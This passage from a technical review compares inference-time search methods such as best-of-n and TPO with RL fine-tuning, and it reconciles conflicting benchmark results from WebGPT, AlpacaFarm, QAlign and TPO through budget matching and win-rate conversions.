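Search still outperforms tuning in the three rows where their budgets are comparable, but the evidence is narrow. One comparison uses response length as the reward, another may have used a poorly trained PPO model, and in the third, search's lead comes mostly from one benchmark.

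Including the scorer's compute doesn't change the winner in any row, because the methods that beat a single tuned answer already use far more compute without it. It matters most when the budgets are otherwise close, as in Faria and Smith's experiment.

### Choices that reverse a result

Several other choices do reverse conclusions:

| Choice | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned side's budget | SFT with TPO beats one Instruct answer by 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, without length control | It loses by 8.0 points when Instruct also uses TPO |
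| Length control | SFT with TPO beats one Instruct answer by 5.6 points | It loses by 3.9 points |
| Number of prompts | TPO uses 0.013% of DPO's training compute on one query | It uses more than the training run after about 7,800 queries |
| Preference labels and judge | PPO beats best-of-n with people | Best-of-1024 beats PPO with a single GPT-4 prompt |
| Automatic judge, in Bhatnagar's image study | Best-of-16 is 9.6 points behind the tuned policy with a detector | It is 2.0 points ahead with a vision-language model |
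| What the comparison matches | Best-of-n beats RL at the same moderate KL | RL beats best-of-n when each is at its peak |
| Task | Best-of-16 beats PPO on school math | PPO beats best-of-16 on chat |

The first row shows why a comparison needs results in all four cells. Giving Instruct the same search also cuts SFT's lead over Instruct on Arena-Hard from 10.7 points to 0.2, and turns a 4.8-point lead on MATH-500 into a 0.4-point deficit. Most of TPO's apparent advantage over Instruct therefore came from applying search only to SFT. The benchmark results don't include TPO on the DPO model, which would have been the cleaner test.

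Some of these reversals are mistakes, but others reflect different questions. A developer with a thousand prompts and one with ten million can reasonably reach opposite conclusions about whether to train. Results on school math and chat can also differ without either being wrong. Length control is different because it changes which method is judged better on the same answers. If the intended users don't value the extra length, the length-controlled result is the better guide.

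### Reconciling WebGPT and AlpacaFarm

WebGPT and AlpacaFarm seem to reach opposite conclusions. In WebGPT, people preferred best-of-n to RL, but in AlpacaFarm they preferred PPO to best-of-n. The number of samples doesn't fully explain this, because best-of-n needed only about four to six samples to match RL in WebGPT but never matched PPO in AlpacaFarm.

The results first need to be put on the same scale, because WebGPT reports win rates against the reference policy, whereas AlpacaFarm reports them against text-davinci-003. The Bradley–Terry model allows an approximate conversion. The log-odds of beating text-davinci-003 are −0.23 for AlpacaFarm's SFT model, 0.03 for best-of-n and 0.20 for PPO. Subtracting the SFT model's log-odds from the other two and converting the differences to probabilities gives the implied win rates of best-of-n and PPO against the SFT model.

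| Method | WebGPT | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from the RL-tuned policy | 58% | 61% (implied) |
| Best-of-16 | 62–64% (estimated) | 56% (implied) |
| Best-of-64 | 68% | not reported |

The WebGPT estimate for best-of-16 uses the same two growth curves as the earlier calculation of its exchange rate. On this scale, RL produced similar gains in the two studies, while best-of-n gains differed more. That gap is only six to eight points and each win rate has sampling error, so this evidence is only suggestive.

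The reward model may explain the disagreement. AlpacaFarm's was much smaller than WebGPT's and was trained on 10,000 comparisons rather than about 16,000. Noisy labels may also have hurt it. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a held-out label disagreed with the majority of three others, and found a rate of 0.35 for human labellers and 0.10 for a single GPT-4 prompt. Best-of-n did overtake PPO when GPT-4 supplied the labels.

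That experiment changed the labels and the judge together, so it doesn't isolate either cause. WebGPT's browsing task may also favour best-of-n. A decisive test would keep AlpacaFarm's prompts and human judges but use a better reward model. If best-of-n then overtook PPO, the reward model would explain most of the disagreement.

### One reward model with opposite results

The QAlign and TPO experiments both use Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter reward model, but their results on MATH-500 are very different. In the QAlign experiments, best-of-1,024 with the 8-billion-parameter SFT model scored only 31.6%, and Faria and Smith conclude that best-of-n isn't effective for real-world alignment. In the TPO experiments, which used the 70-billion-parameter SFT model, TPO raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.0%.

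The number of candidates probably explains part of the disagreement. TPO chose from 15 responses rather than 1,024, and Faria and Smith's best-of-n had already peaked at a smaller n. TPO also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1.0, used a larger policy, and let that policy revise its answers.

Together, the results support the narrower conclusion that this reward model selects poorly from 1,024 samples of the smaller policy but can help a search with far fewer candidates. Running best-of-15 on both policies at the same temperature would show how much of TPO's gain comes from the revisions.

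### Disagreements that remain

Matching the budget doesn't settle whether token-by-token search beats PPO. Han and colleagues' method still outperformed PPO at a similar inference budget, but adjusting the FLOP count can't show how a better-trained PPO model would have performed.

The conflict between Han et al. and Mudgal et al. over token-by-token steering is also unresolved. The two teams used different policies, scorers and scorer training methods. Only an experiment with one policy and one reward model could separate the effects of these differences.
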